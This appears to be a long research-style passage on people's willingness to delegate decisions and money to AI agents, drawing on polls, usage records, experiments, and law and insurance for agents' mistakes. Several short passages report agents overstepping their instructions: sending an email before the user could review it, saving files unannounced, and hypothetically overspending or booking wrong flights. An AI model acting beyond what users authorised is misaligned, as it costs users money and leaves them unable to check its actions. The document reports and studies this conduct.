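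Whether this saver delegates too much depends on the alternative. Without a manager, the same $7,500 in stocks would have earned $375 more than the bank, so the saver pays $150 for reassurance. But without the manager, the saver would have invested only $2,500 in stocks and earned less. The fee resembles a control premium in reverse, because the saver gives up money to avoid handling the risk personally.

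More worryingly, when clients are too optimistic about last year's best-performing funds, a trusted manager can earn more by selling them those funds than by correcting their beliefs. The advisers in Mullainathan and colleagues' study behaved in much this way. The Canadian evidence suggests that many advisers don't need to pander, because they share their clients' optimism. The effect on clients is similar, and trust makes the mistake larger by encouraging them to invest more in those funds.

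*Money Doctors* presents a theory that survey or account data can't easily confirm. People with advisers may hold more stocks because the adviser calms them, or because people who already want stocks are more likely to look for an adviser. A stronger test would randomly assign savers to a familiar adviser or an equally skilled stranger, charge both groups the same fee, and compare how much they invested.

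## Surveys and usage records of AI agents

In surveys, many people say they would let an AI agent help with a task but not spend their money. Sales records from late 2026 seem consistent with this, since AI agents completed very few purchases. Records from coding agents, however, show that as programmers gained experience, they gave the agents more freedom, even though the default settings required a programmer to approve every action.

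### Which tasks people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked participants how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Participants chose the entire task in 15% of their 2,601 answers and none of it in 16%. Most answers fell in between.

Participants wanted the most automation in travel and communication, and the least in mental health, where 32% of answers were "none". They were divided on personal finance, where they would hand over the entire task in 17% of cases and none of it in 19%, both slightly above average.

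Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* concludes that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or makes the final decision. One participant wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Participants asked the AI to assist in about two-thirds of the usable descriptions and to carry out the task in about half, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. The descriptions are therefore better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they insist on final authority, though some participants may have assumed that the AI would need their approval. All the participants had used AI before and 62%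 had a positive attitude to it, so they were probably more willing to delegate than the general public.

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. People were most willing to use AI as a companion, followed by a mental health adviser and a teacher for their child. They were least willing to use it as a doctor.

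The four statements required different levels of trust. The companion would "support me in day-to-day tasks", which could also describe a calendar app. The mental health statement mentioned only a "minor" challenge, while the medical one was about letting an AI doctor diagnose an illness, with no limit on how serious it was. Mental health came second in this ranking but last in the American survey, whose scenarios included support for people in emotional distress. The international survey also dates from July and August 2023, when few people had used anything like a current AI agent.

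People were more willing to let AI teach their child than to let it diagnose their own illness. They may be most reluctant to delegate decisions about their own lives, or they may think a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a bad lesson.

Trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness for all four roles. Yankouskaya and colleagues still found gaps of nearly 30 percentage points between countries after adjusting for this trust, mood and optimism. A result from one country therefore poorly predicts what people elsewhere would delegate.

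### Polls about spending money

Most polls about letting AI agents spend money come from companies with something to sell. SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, surveyed 2,026 American adults. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of them used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. At least 18% were therefore weekly users who felt this discomfort, so regular use doesn't always remove it.

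SEON's poll probably measures fear of fraud better than reluctance to delegate decisions. It asked about purchases that people "had requested", and a shopper who asks an agent to buy a particular kettle has already made the decision and is only handing over the payment. When asked about their main concern, 20% chose a scammer gaining access to the agent or their accounts, and another 20% chose the agent sharing information without permission. Neither concern is about the agent choosing the wrong product.

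Signicat, which sells digital identity checks, polled European consumers. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 65% welcomed AI help with tasks such as finding information and completing forms, while 69% were uncomfortable letting AI make purchases for them. At least 34% must have held both views. These people seem to object to some uses of the software rather than to the software itself.

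Several other polls asked similar questions. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a survey the research firm ran in the United States, Britain and Canada. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,750 consumers in five European countries, conducted for the payments company Ecommpay. Digital Transactions (2026) gives a figure from late 2025 that seems to contradict the others.

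| Poll | What the AI agent would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by Digital Transactions | Make purchases for the person | 70% at least somewhat comfortable |
| SEON | Use the person's card for a purchase they requested | 50% uncomfortable |
| Signicat | Make purchases on the person's behalf | 69% uncomfortable |
| Forrester | Complete a purchase and pay autonomously | About 75% uncomfortable |
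| Ecommpay | Complete purchases with the person's approval | 13.9% want this |

More people were uncomfortable with agents that act "autonomously" than with agents that pay for something the person requested. The first and third rows describe almost the same thing but give nearly opposite results. The category "at least somewhat comfortable" includes people with only mild enthusiasm, and the polls took place at different times and in different places. Ecommpay's low figure measures whether people want a service, and a person can be comfortable with a service without wanting it.

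The companies' commercial interests may affect which questions they ask and which answers they publicise. SEON and Signicat benefit if retailers think customers need more protection from fraud, and Visa benefits if retailers prepare for AI agents. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) emphasises that 48% of online shoppers used AI while researching their latest purchase, though it also reports that they are cautious about payment. A single percentage from one of these polls deserves little weight, although these interests don't show that the figures are wrong.

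Comparisons within a poll are more useful, because the same people answer both questions. In Signicat's poll, 19% would trust AI with a small purchase and only 8% with an expensive one. In an American poll reported in PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026), 63% would let an AI agent compare credit offers, but 49% would let it apply for credit. PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit* adds that people were less willing to let an agent submit an application than do research, even when they had to approve the application first.

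More Americans would let an agent apply for credit than Europeans would let one make a small purchase. This may be because an applicant can usually turn down the loan, even though applying for credit sounds more serious. The result could also come from differences between the countries or in how the questions were worded, so it is only weak evidence that people care about being able to back out.

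### Purchases that agents completed

On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Ndidi Oteh, an executive at the consultancy Accenture, who put the agents' share of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases below 1% and predicted that it could reach 10% a year later.

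AI agents make far fewer purchases than the polls suggest. If the 19% of people who would trust AI with a small purchase let it make one in ten of their purchases, agents would place about 1.9% of orders, more than 100 times their actual share on Black Friday.

*AI shopping agents are reaching retailers* (Sandle, 2026) attributes the gap between research and purchases to consumers' reluctance to hand over control. Reluctance probably explains part of the gap, but some people who wanted an agent to buy for them couldn't have used one. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers give them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Amazon keeps outside agents off its site (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026).

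Order counts also miss much of the agents' influence. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to compare products, finds a new retailer through it and then buys elsewhere. The records would show her deciding alone. If she bought whatever the agent recommended without checking it, she kept the right to decide, but the agent had the real authority.

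#### The few who let agents buy

A small number of people already let agents handle the whole purchase, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter, another fraud-prevention company, tracks these orders among the merchants that use its software. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. The increase is so large partly because there were hardly any such orders the year before.

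Orders placed by agents averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. If people delegated only small purchases, the agents' average should have been lower. But early users of shopping agents may be richer than other shoppers, or may use agents mainly for products that take a long time to compare, such as electronics. An agent may also choose a more expensive product than its user would have, as some AI models did for wealthy travellers in Priyanshu and colleagues' tests.

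Forter's figures therefore don't contradict Signicat's. A wealthy user might let an agent spend $200 on headphones but not $2,000 on a sofa, while most people let it buy nothing. To find out how stakes affect delegation, researchers would need to know both what each user bought personally and what the agent bought.

### Coding agents and experience

Coding agents write and run software for their users. Companies that sell these agents can track how the same person uses them over hundreds of sessions, so their records are much more detailed than retailers' order counts.

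Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Anthropic thinks that with experience, people move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one.

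Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than disagreement. In 32% of interruptions, they were adding missing technical information or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't prove that experience made anyone more willing to delegate. People who dislike giving software so much freedom may be more likely to stop using it. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 of them always let it act without approval while the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using it but only 30 of the 80 do, then 20 of the remaining 50 users, or 40%, let it act without approval, although nobody has changed their behavior.

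The agent may also have improved while its users gained experience. When Anthropic's own staff used it, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because they had become familiar with the agent or because they noticed that it had improved. If they were only responding to its results, the expected-harm explanation is enough to account for the change.

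Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns, about one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic has some evidence that better models don't fully explain this increase, since it was steady instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. But users may need a few weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also produce a steady rise.

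#### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, and that 25% of sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing users' approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to present approval as a formality.

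Most requests were for routine commands, and one would expect a high approval rate if the agent usually asks to do sensible things. Users rejected about one request in 33. If they spent ten seconds on each request, they spent five and a half minutes for every action they stopped. That is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have put a file in the wrong folder.

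Users were much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. They seem to have cared more about deciding what the agent should do than about supervising each step. This would be a sensible division of work, because one objection to a plan can prevent dozens of unwanted actions. A saver could similarly question an AI agent's investment strategy and then let the agent place the forty orders needed to carry it out.

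In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for many customers. Before then, people who let the agent act without their approval had usually chosen to do so. Now many who do so may never have looked at the setting, so later records will be harder to interpret.

Coding is also an unusually favourable case for delegation. Anthropic notes that programmers can test code by running it, whereas checking legal or financial work may take as much expertise as doing it. Many programmers also work for an employer who bears much of the consequences of a mistake. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether they would let an agent manage their own savings.

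### Household appliances and savings

Some electricity companies pay households for permission to switch off their air conditioning when power is scarce. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, cites a review of 32 such programmes in which an average of 9.4% of households took part, with a range of 0.3% to 30.4%. The house only gets warm for a while, so most people wouldn't risk much by joining.

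Low enrolment doesn't show that people refused because they value control, since some households may distrust the electricity company and others may never have read the letter. Korting therefore designed a laboratory experiment based on a choice between two contracts.

Suppose that an hour of cooling is worth $3 to a household. Under the first contract, the company switches off the air conditioning on one hot day in ten. Under the second, it charges $3.35 for an hour's cooling on that day, so the household switches off the air conditioning itself. The house is equally warm and the bill is the same, so a household that cares only about results should like both contracts equally, while one that values control should prefer the second.

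In the experiment, students earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle. They had 30 seconds but could sometimes pay for 60. In one version, they had an 80% chance of being able to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being able to buy it at all. They stated the highest fixed price they would accept instead of facing that uncertainty. For someone who doesn't mind risk or care about control, the answer should be

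(1 − p) × c + p × w,

where p is the chance of losing the option, c is the usual price and w is what the extra time is worth to the student. If w is $3, this comes to $1.60.

Students' answers were on average 9% to 32% higher than Korting predicted, depending on the calculation. For a predicted amount of $1.60, this means they would accept a fixed price of $1.74 to $2.11. When Korting doubled the reward for each word, this premium nearly doubled too, as it did in Bartling and colleagues' experiment.

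The students lost the option by chance, so they had no agent to distrust. But they may have overestimated how useful it would be, and their explanations of their choices were consistent with this. Korting excluded 137 people for reasons such as inattention or inconsistent answers, leaving 180, so the result applies to people who understood a fairly demanding task.

Robo-advisers, automated services such as Betterment and Wealthfront that choose and adjust a client's investments, are a closer comparison for a saver with $10,000, because their clients delegate a financial decision to software and bear the result. But clients may choose a robo-adviser because it costs less than a human adviser, and the service usually picks from a limited set of diversified funds. Someone happy with this arrangement could still refuse to let an AI agent trade without restrictions.

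### Stakes, reversibility, ease of checking or familiarity?

In Signicat's poll, more than half of the people who would trust AI with a small purchase would not trust it with an expensive one. Economic theory can explain this without assuming that people value control for its own sake, because an agent's mistakes may cost more as the price rises, while the time it saves stays the same.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, participants rated how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much they wanted to automate once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. But people may trust AI less with tasks that matter more to them. If so, adjusting for trust would hide much of the effect of stakes.

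Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. Trust was 0.83 points higher in travel than in mental health, which would account for about 0.4 of the 0.9-point difference in desired automation between the two. Other factors, such as the value of talking to a person, must account for the rest.

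#### An email that nobody previewed

The students in Pochampally's study rated five tasks on a scale from 1 to 5 after an AI agent had carried them out. The table shows their average ratings.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
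| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the assignment check, which had the highest stakes, the agent only identified the correct file, so the students could look at it before submitting anything. They could also have checked the email in less than a minute, but the agent sent it before they had a chance to read it. Whether an action can be undone matters most when the user can't check it beforehand.

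Pochampally calls the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even though it did the job well. The instructions, however, told students to use the agent to draft and send the email. One student admitted asking the agent to send it but still thought someone should have reviewed it first. The agent had followed the instruction, but the student took the instruction to permit less than it literally said.

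The email task is also weaker evidence than the other tasks that students regretted a successful action, because they rated the email the least successful, and some may have disliked what it said. All 20 students mentioned the lack of a confirmation step, but the question asked for the most confusing or risky part of the task. They were also using a test email account and invented documents, so a poor email was unlikely to damage anyone's reputation.

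The agent also surprised some students by saving a file without telling them while it planned the schedule, and eight of the 20 commented on this. The file was harmless and easy to delete, but they objected to not knowing what the agent had done. Better reporting could fix this without giving them more control.

In SEON's poll, 42% said that being able to reverse mistakes would increase their trust in AI agents, and 50% said the same of human support when something goes wrong. Someone who can't cancel a wrong flight booking alone may still feel safe if an employee can do it. Another 23% said that nothing would increase their trust.

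Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users may have been reluctant to delegate actions they couldn't undo, or their work may have involved few such actions. Nearly half of the agent actions involved software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of their work. Testing whether users held back irreversible actions would also require records of what they did themselves.

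#### Familiarity and its limits

People who had already used AI for a particular task wanted slightly more of it automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. How often people used AI in general made no clear difference. This suggests that people learn which tasks an agent does well rather than becoming comfortable with AI as a whole. However, people who already wanted to automate a task may have been the first to use AI for it.

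People may also delegate out of need. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, found that pressure and experience with AI both predicted who was ready to hand over control first. For example, a parent with no free evenings may accept a mistake in the grocery order that a retired person would rather avoid.

Agents also get more freedom on harder tasks. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. People may still want control when more is at stake, but a complex task can require hundreds of steps, and approving each one takes too long. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

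Usage records rarely separate the effects of price, reversibility, ease of checking and past experience with the agent, because these tend to occur together. Suppose a traveller lets an agent book a $40 train ticket but books a $900 flight personally. The flight costs more, is harder to cancel and has baggage rules that take longer to check, and the traveller may have used the agent for trains before. Any of these differences could explain the choice. If the traveller would let the agent book the same flight with a refundable ticket, price alone can't explain it.

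Usage records also don't show why people don't use an agent. In retailers' order data, a JPMorgan customer whose agent couldn't pay looks the same as a customer who never wanted an agent to buy anything.

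## Law, insurance and guarantees that move the loss

If people won't let an AI agent spend their money because they would pay for its mistakes, they should become more willing once someone else pays. Courts, card companies and insurers can all move the loss, but so far they have done little for people whose own AI agent buys the wrong thing.

### A company's chatbot and a customer's own agent

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied, but the airline didn't accept retroactive applications. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay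 C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

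This decision is of limited help to people who delegate. Moffatt personally bought the tickets after taking advice from the seller's chatbot, whereas a person who delegates a purchase uses their own agent to buy. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that produced terms putting the risk on the customer might have won.

*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that American law doesn't hold AI agents themselves responsible. A person or company therefore has to bear the loss, and when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, that is often the user.

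Suppose a user allows an AI agent to spend $300 on a flight, and it takes $900 from their bank account. If a thief had taken the money, a user who reported it within two days would owe at most $50. But under the official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

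Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which excludes an AI agent, but the user may still bear the loss. If the company running the agent counts as the person with access, the user is liable for what it does. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) calls the user's liability uncertain, while the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers the question largely settled against the user. Goodwin's view seems more convincing for ordinary mistakes. The answer is less clear when a criminal takes over the agent, because Regulation E protects consumers when someone gets access through fraud.

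Credit cards give users more room to object. The table compares the main American rules.

| Payment | A thief makes it | The user's AI agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | User owes at most $50 if they report it within two days, or $500 within 60 days | User probably owes the full amount |
| By consumer credit card | User owes at most $50 | Probably authorised, but the user can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
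| From a business's bank account | Business generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The same |

The major card networks go further than the law and charge cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments. But this doesn't help a user whose agent had authority to pay and chose badly.

When a credit card customer wins a dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns that customers who merely dislike what an agent chose have a reason to describe their complaint as a delivery problem. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this cost to the company that provides the agent, but small merchants often can't. This protection may therefore make customers more willing to use agents but merchants less willing to accept them.

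#### Suing the provider

The user might instead claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight meeting every stated requirement, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user never asked for a longer connection, though any traveller would want one. No American statute settles who should pay, so the answer depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

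Many such claims are too small to pursue. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers could bring small claims successfully. Suppose a fault costs 10,000 users $50 each. The provider has caused $500,000 of harm, but few people would sue for $50, and providers often use arbitration clauses that stop users from suing as a group. The provider therefore has less reason to fix the fault, even though only the provider can see it across thousands of accounts.

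Officials disagree about what to do. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney argues that providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, wants the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, to update Regulation E so that users can dispute such purchases. But according to Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson argued in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

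### Refunds for an agent's mistakes

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from AI agents' mistakes, as Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a future service for its US credit cards. To provide this protection, the company must have registered the agent and received a record of what the customer approved. If the purchase differs from that record, the customer first tries to return it. American Express then covers eligible charges, including other reasonable costs the mistake caused.

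If a customer asks for black running shoes in size 9 for under $100 and the agent buys size 7, the mistake is easy to prove. If the customer asks for the "best" running shoes under $100 and dislikes the agent's choice, American Express may refuse the claim, because its terms give "best" as an example of a request too subjective to verify.

This exclusion is understandable, since without it anyone could get a refund by changing their mind. But people often delegate because they want the agent to use its judgment, and the guarantee is weakest in those cases. It would work well for an instruction to buy a specified fund and badly for "invest this sensibly".

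Other card companies have concentrated on preventing and documenting mistakes. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce spending limits and keep records. These records can help a user prove that an agent disobeyed, but they don't entitle the user to a refund. The AI company TinyFish reports that Visa's rules also require cardholders to acknowledge their responsibility, and that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category specifically for agents.

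In an interview for Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Mastercard's Ed McLaughlin emphasises knowing which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, with a human able to refuse. These controls have limits. In Umoh's example, an agent stays within budget but still books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. Mastercard also promises "guaranteed settlement" for payments between machines, but this covers only the payment and not the quality of the purchase.

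Some vendors charge only for successful results. Intercom, for example, has charged businesses $0.99 for each customer question its AI agent resolves. If the agent fails, the business saves the fee, but a wrong answer could cost its customer hundreds of dollars. Such pricing also requires a good measure of success. Moffatt had no reason to complain until the airline refused the refund, so a vendor might have counted the chatbot's wrong answer as a resolved question.

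### When the company can't pay

A right to compensation is worth little if the company responsible can't pay. Economists and lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't collect more than the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that being judgment-proof also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm.

Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets runs an AI agent that controls a cold store. Each year there is a 2% chance of a failure that would destroy $1 million of a customer's medicines. A $3,000 alarm would halve that chance. The alarm is worth buying because it prevents an average of $10,000 of harm. But the company can lose only its $50,000, so the alarm saves it just $500 on average. The company doesn't buy it, and if the medicines spoil, the customer recovers at most 5% of their value.

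Now suppose the law requires the company to insure against the full $1 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $20,000 without the alarm and $10,000 with it. The alarm costs $3,000 and lowers the premium by $10,000, so the company buys it. The customer receives full compensation if the store fails.

This works only if the insurer can check for the alarm. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without one, and the company saves nothing by installing it. The company would then refuse even a $300 alarm, which it would have bought without insurance to protect its own $50,000. Shavell later argued that whether compulsory insurance improves care depends crucially on what the insurer can observe. The insurer could make the company pay the first $50,000 of any loss, but that would only restore the original $500 incentive.

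The law could instead require the company to keep more of its own money at risk. If that amount were above $300,000, the $3,000 alarm would be worthwhile for the company, since the alarm reduces the chance of losing the money by one percentage point. A company with exactly $300,000 would still leave the customer $700,000 short after a failure. The requirement might also exclude small companies that run the store safely but can't set aside that much.

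Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than insurance causes by encouraging carelessness. Insurers can inspect companies, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. But they have sometimes competed for customers by setting premiums too low, or encouraged companies to hide information and meet formal requirements without becoming safer.

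Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. For small risks and faulty products, companies already have more reason to be careful because customers can go elsewhere. He therefore proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for the leading AI developers, preferably through a specialised insurer they own jointly. A developer couldn't insure itself through a subsidiary, because that would keep the risk within the same company. The proposal would do little for someone whose agent buys the wrong flight. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the subject, though the company didn't fund the research.

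#### Insurance already on sale

Businesses can already buy some insurance for AI mistakes. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might cover losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. But a customer like Moffatt could also get a wrong answer from a chatbot that is still 95% accurate, and the policy might not cover that loss because the insurer expected some errors.

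Liability insurance also pays only what the insured company owes. If the contract makes the user responsible for bad investments, the provider may owe the user nothing, and then its insurer owes nothing either. A user of a "fully insured" provider therefore still needs to know whether the contract gives them a claim.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026. This would help people defrauded by someone else's agent, but it would probably help less when an agent loses its own user's savings, because the user isn't a third party in the ordinary sense. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

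### Giving an AI agent something to lose

Software has no money of its own, but the law could let it control some. Roman law similarly let an owner give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with, and people who dealt with the slave could generally sue the owner only up to the fund's value. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for AI systems.

Such a fund would limit how much a user could owe to others. A user who gives an agent $500 knows the most they can lose, and may delegate more readily. But the $500 is the user's own money, so the fund doesn't compensate them for a bad decision. It also creates the same problem as the cold store if an agent with a $50,000 fund can do $1 million of harm.

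In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues compare AI agents to ships. A court can seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it causes, even if its owner is abroad or hiding behind several companies. They suggest a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds, especially if the agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

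Software is harder to seize than a ship, because a copy can appear elsewhere under another name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also point out that an agent may divide its work among many copies, some of which no longer exist by the time the police arrive. They propose a legal entity called an "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be a defendant, and any action in its name would need a digital certificate linking that action to the owners.

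A deposit can make it expensive to start again under a new identity. Suppose an agent can earn its owner $5,000 by cheating a customer. If the only penalty is a ban and registering a copy costs $10, the owner still gains $4,990. If each registration requires a $6,000 deposit that the owner loses when the agent cheats, the owner loses $1,000 overall. If only half of the cheating is detected, the deposit has to exceed $10,000. Raising it further deters more cheating but keeps out more honest newcomers.

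This deposit influences the owner, who can choose a better agent or supervise it more closely. Arbel and colleagues want penalties to influence the AI systems too. They argue that AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would try to avoid losing either. That argument works best for agents with long-term goals, because an agent whose only goal is to book a hotel for tonight has no use for computing power tomorrow.

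Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests that agents without money could offer their reputation as collateral. An agent that broke a contract would lose part of a public score based on its past work. But Xu also writes that machines have no motivation of their own and that nobody can shame or meaningfully fine them. If so, a bad score would help future customers avoid the agent but give the agent itself no reason to keep its contracts.

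Xu's other proposal is to hold payment until a program verifies that the agent has done the work. This depends less on motivation, but it suits tasks with a definite answer, because a program can confirm that an agent delivered a file but not that it chose the right pension fund.

### Staged delegation in Utah

Utah has gradually let AI take over some medical decisions. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The AI chooses from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

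The first 100 approvals protect those patients but don't establish that the AI is safe. An AI that made a serious mistake in 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without one, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. The later reviews therefore provide much better evidence about the AI, although by then a patient may already be using the wrong cream. Meanwhile, the short list of treatments limits the harm.

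A change in supervision doesn't necessarily change malpractice risk. While a physician approves each prescription, an injured patient may have a claim against the physician as well as the company. Once physicians stop approving prescriptions, the claim is more likely to be against the company alone. Doctronic, which runs an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, has said it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But an insurer normally pays only if the patient can show that the care fell below the required standard, and that standard remains unsettled for software.

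The pilots also can't show whether insurance makes patients more willing to use AI. Patients may sign up because the AI is quicker or cheaper than seeing a doctor, and most probably don't know who would pay if something went wrong.

### Does moving the loss make people delegate more?

The Consumer Bankers Association cites a precedent from 1978, when Congress limited how much consumers could lose to unauthorised electronic payments. The association believes this gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards. The explanation is plausible, but the association doesn't test it. Card payments also became more convenient over the same decades, and more shops accepted them.

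In a survey by the payments company Worldpay, 50% of consumers said fraud protection would make them trust AI shopping more. Fraud protection would refund money taken by a criminal, but not necessarily money the user's own agent spent badly. Respondents were also predicting their feelings rather than describing what they had done. In research by Mastercard, consumers who didn't trust AI agents were concerned about control as well as security and privacy, and a refund wouldn't give them more control.

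Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, described many consumers in September 2026 as still reluctant to let AI make the final decision. This doesn't show that guarantees fail, because American Express had described its protection as a future service and many shoppers had probably never heard of it.

A randomised experiment could settle the question more directly. If an agent wasted the full $100 on 5% of $100 purchases, a refund guarantee would be worth an average of $5 per purchase. Researchers could offer one group the agent alone, another the agent with the guarantee, and a third the agent with a $5 discount on every purchase. If the guarantee did not lead more people to use the agent, fear of losing money would be a poor explanation for their reluctance. If the discount increased use as much as the guarantee did, people might have just wanted a cheaper service.

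The guarantee might work better than the discount because people dislike risk. People might also take the guarantee as evidence that the agent is accurate. A provider that refunds every mistake pays an average of $1 per $100 purchase if its agent is wrong 1% of the time, and $20 if it is wrong 20% of the time, so only a provider with an accurate agent could easily afford the guarantee. Telling all participants the true error rate would rule out this second explanation.

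Existing payment records could provide a weaker test. Credit cards give users better grounds for a dispute than debit cards, so people who worry about losses should be especially likely to use credit cards when an agent buys for them. Researchers could compare those payments with how the same people pay when they shop for themselves. However, people who don't know the dispute rules can't respond to them, and some agents may accept only one kind of card.

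Even a perfect guarantee would leave some people reluctant to delegate. Many participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment were willing to pay just to choose for themselves, and a refund would not satisfy that preference. It also may not relieve someone who would feel guilty about having trusted the agent.

### What money can't replace

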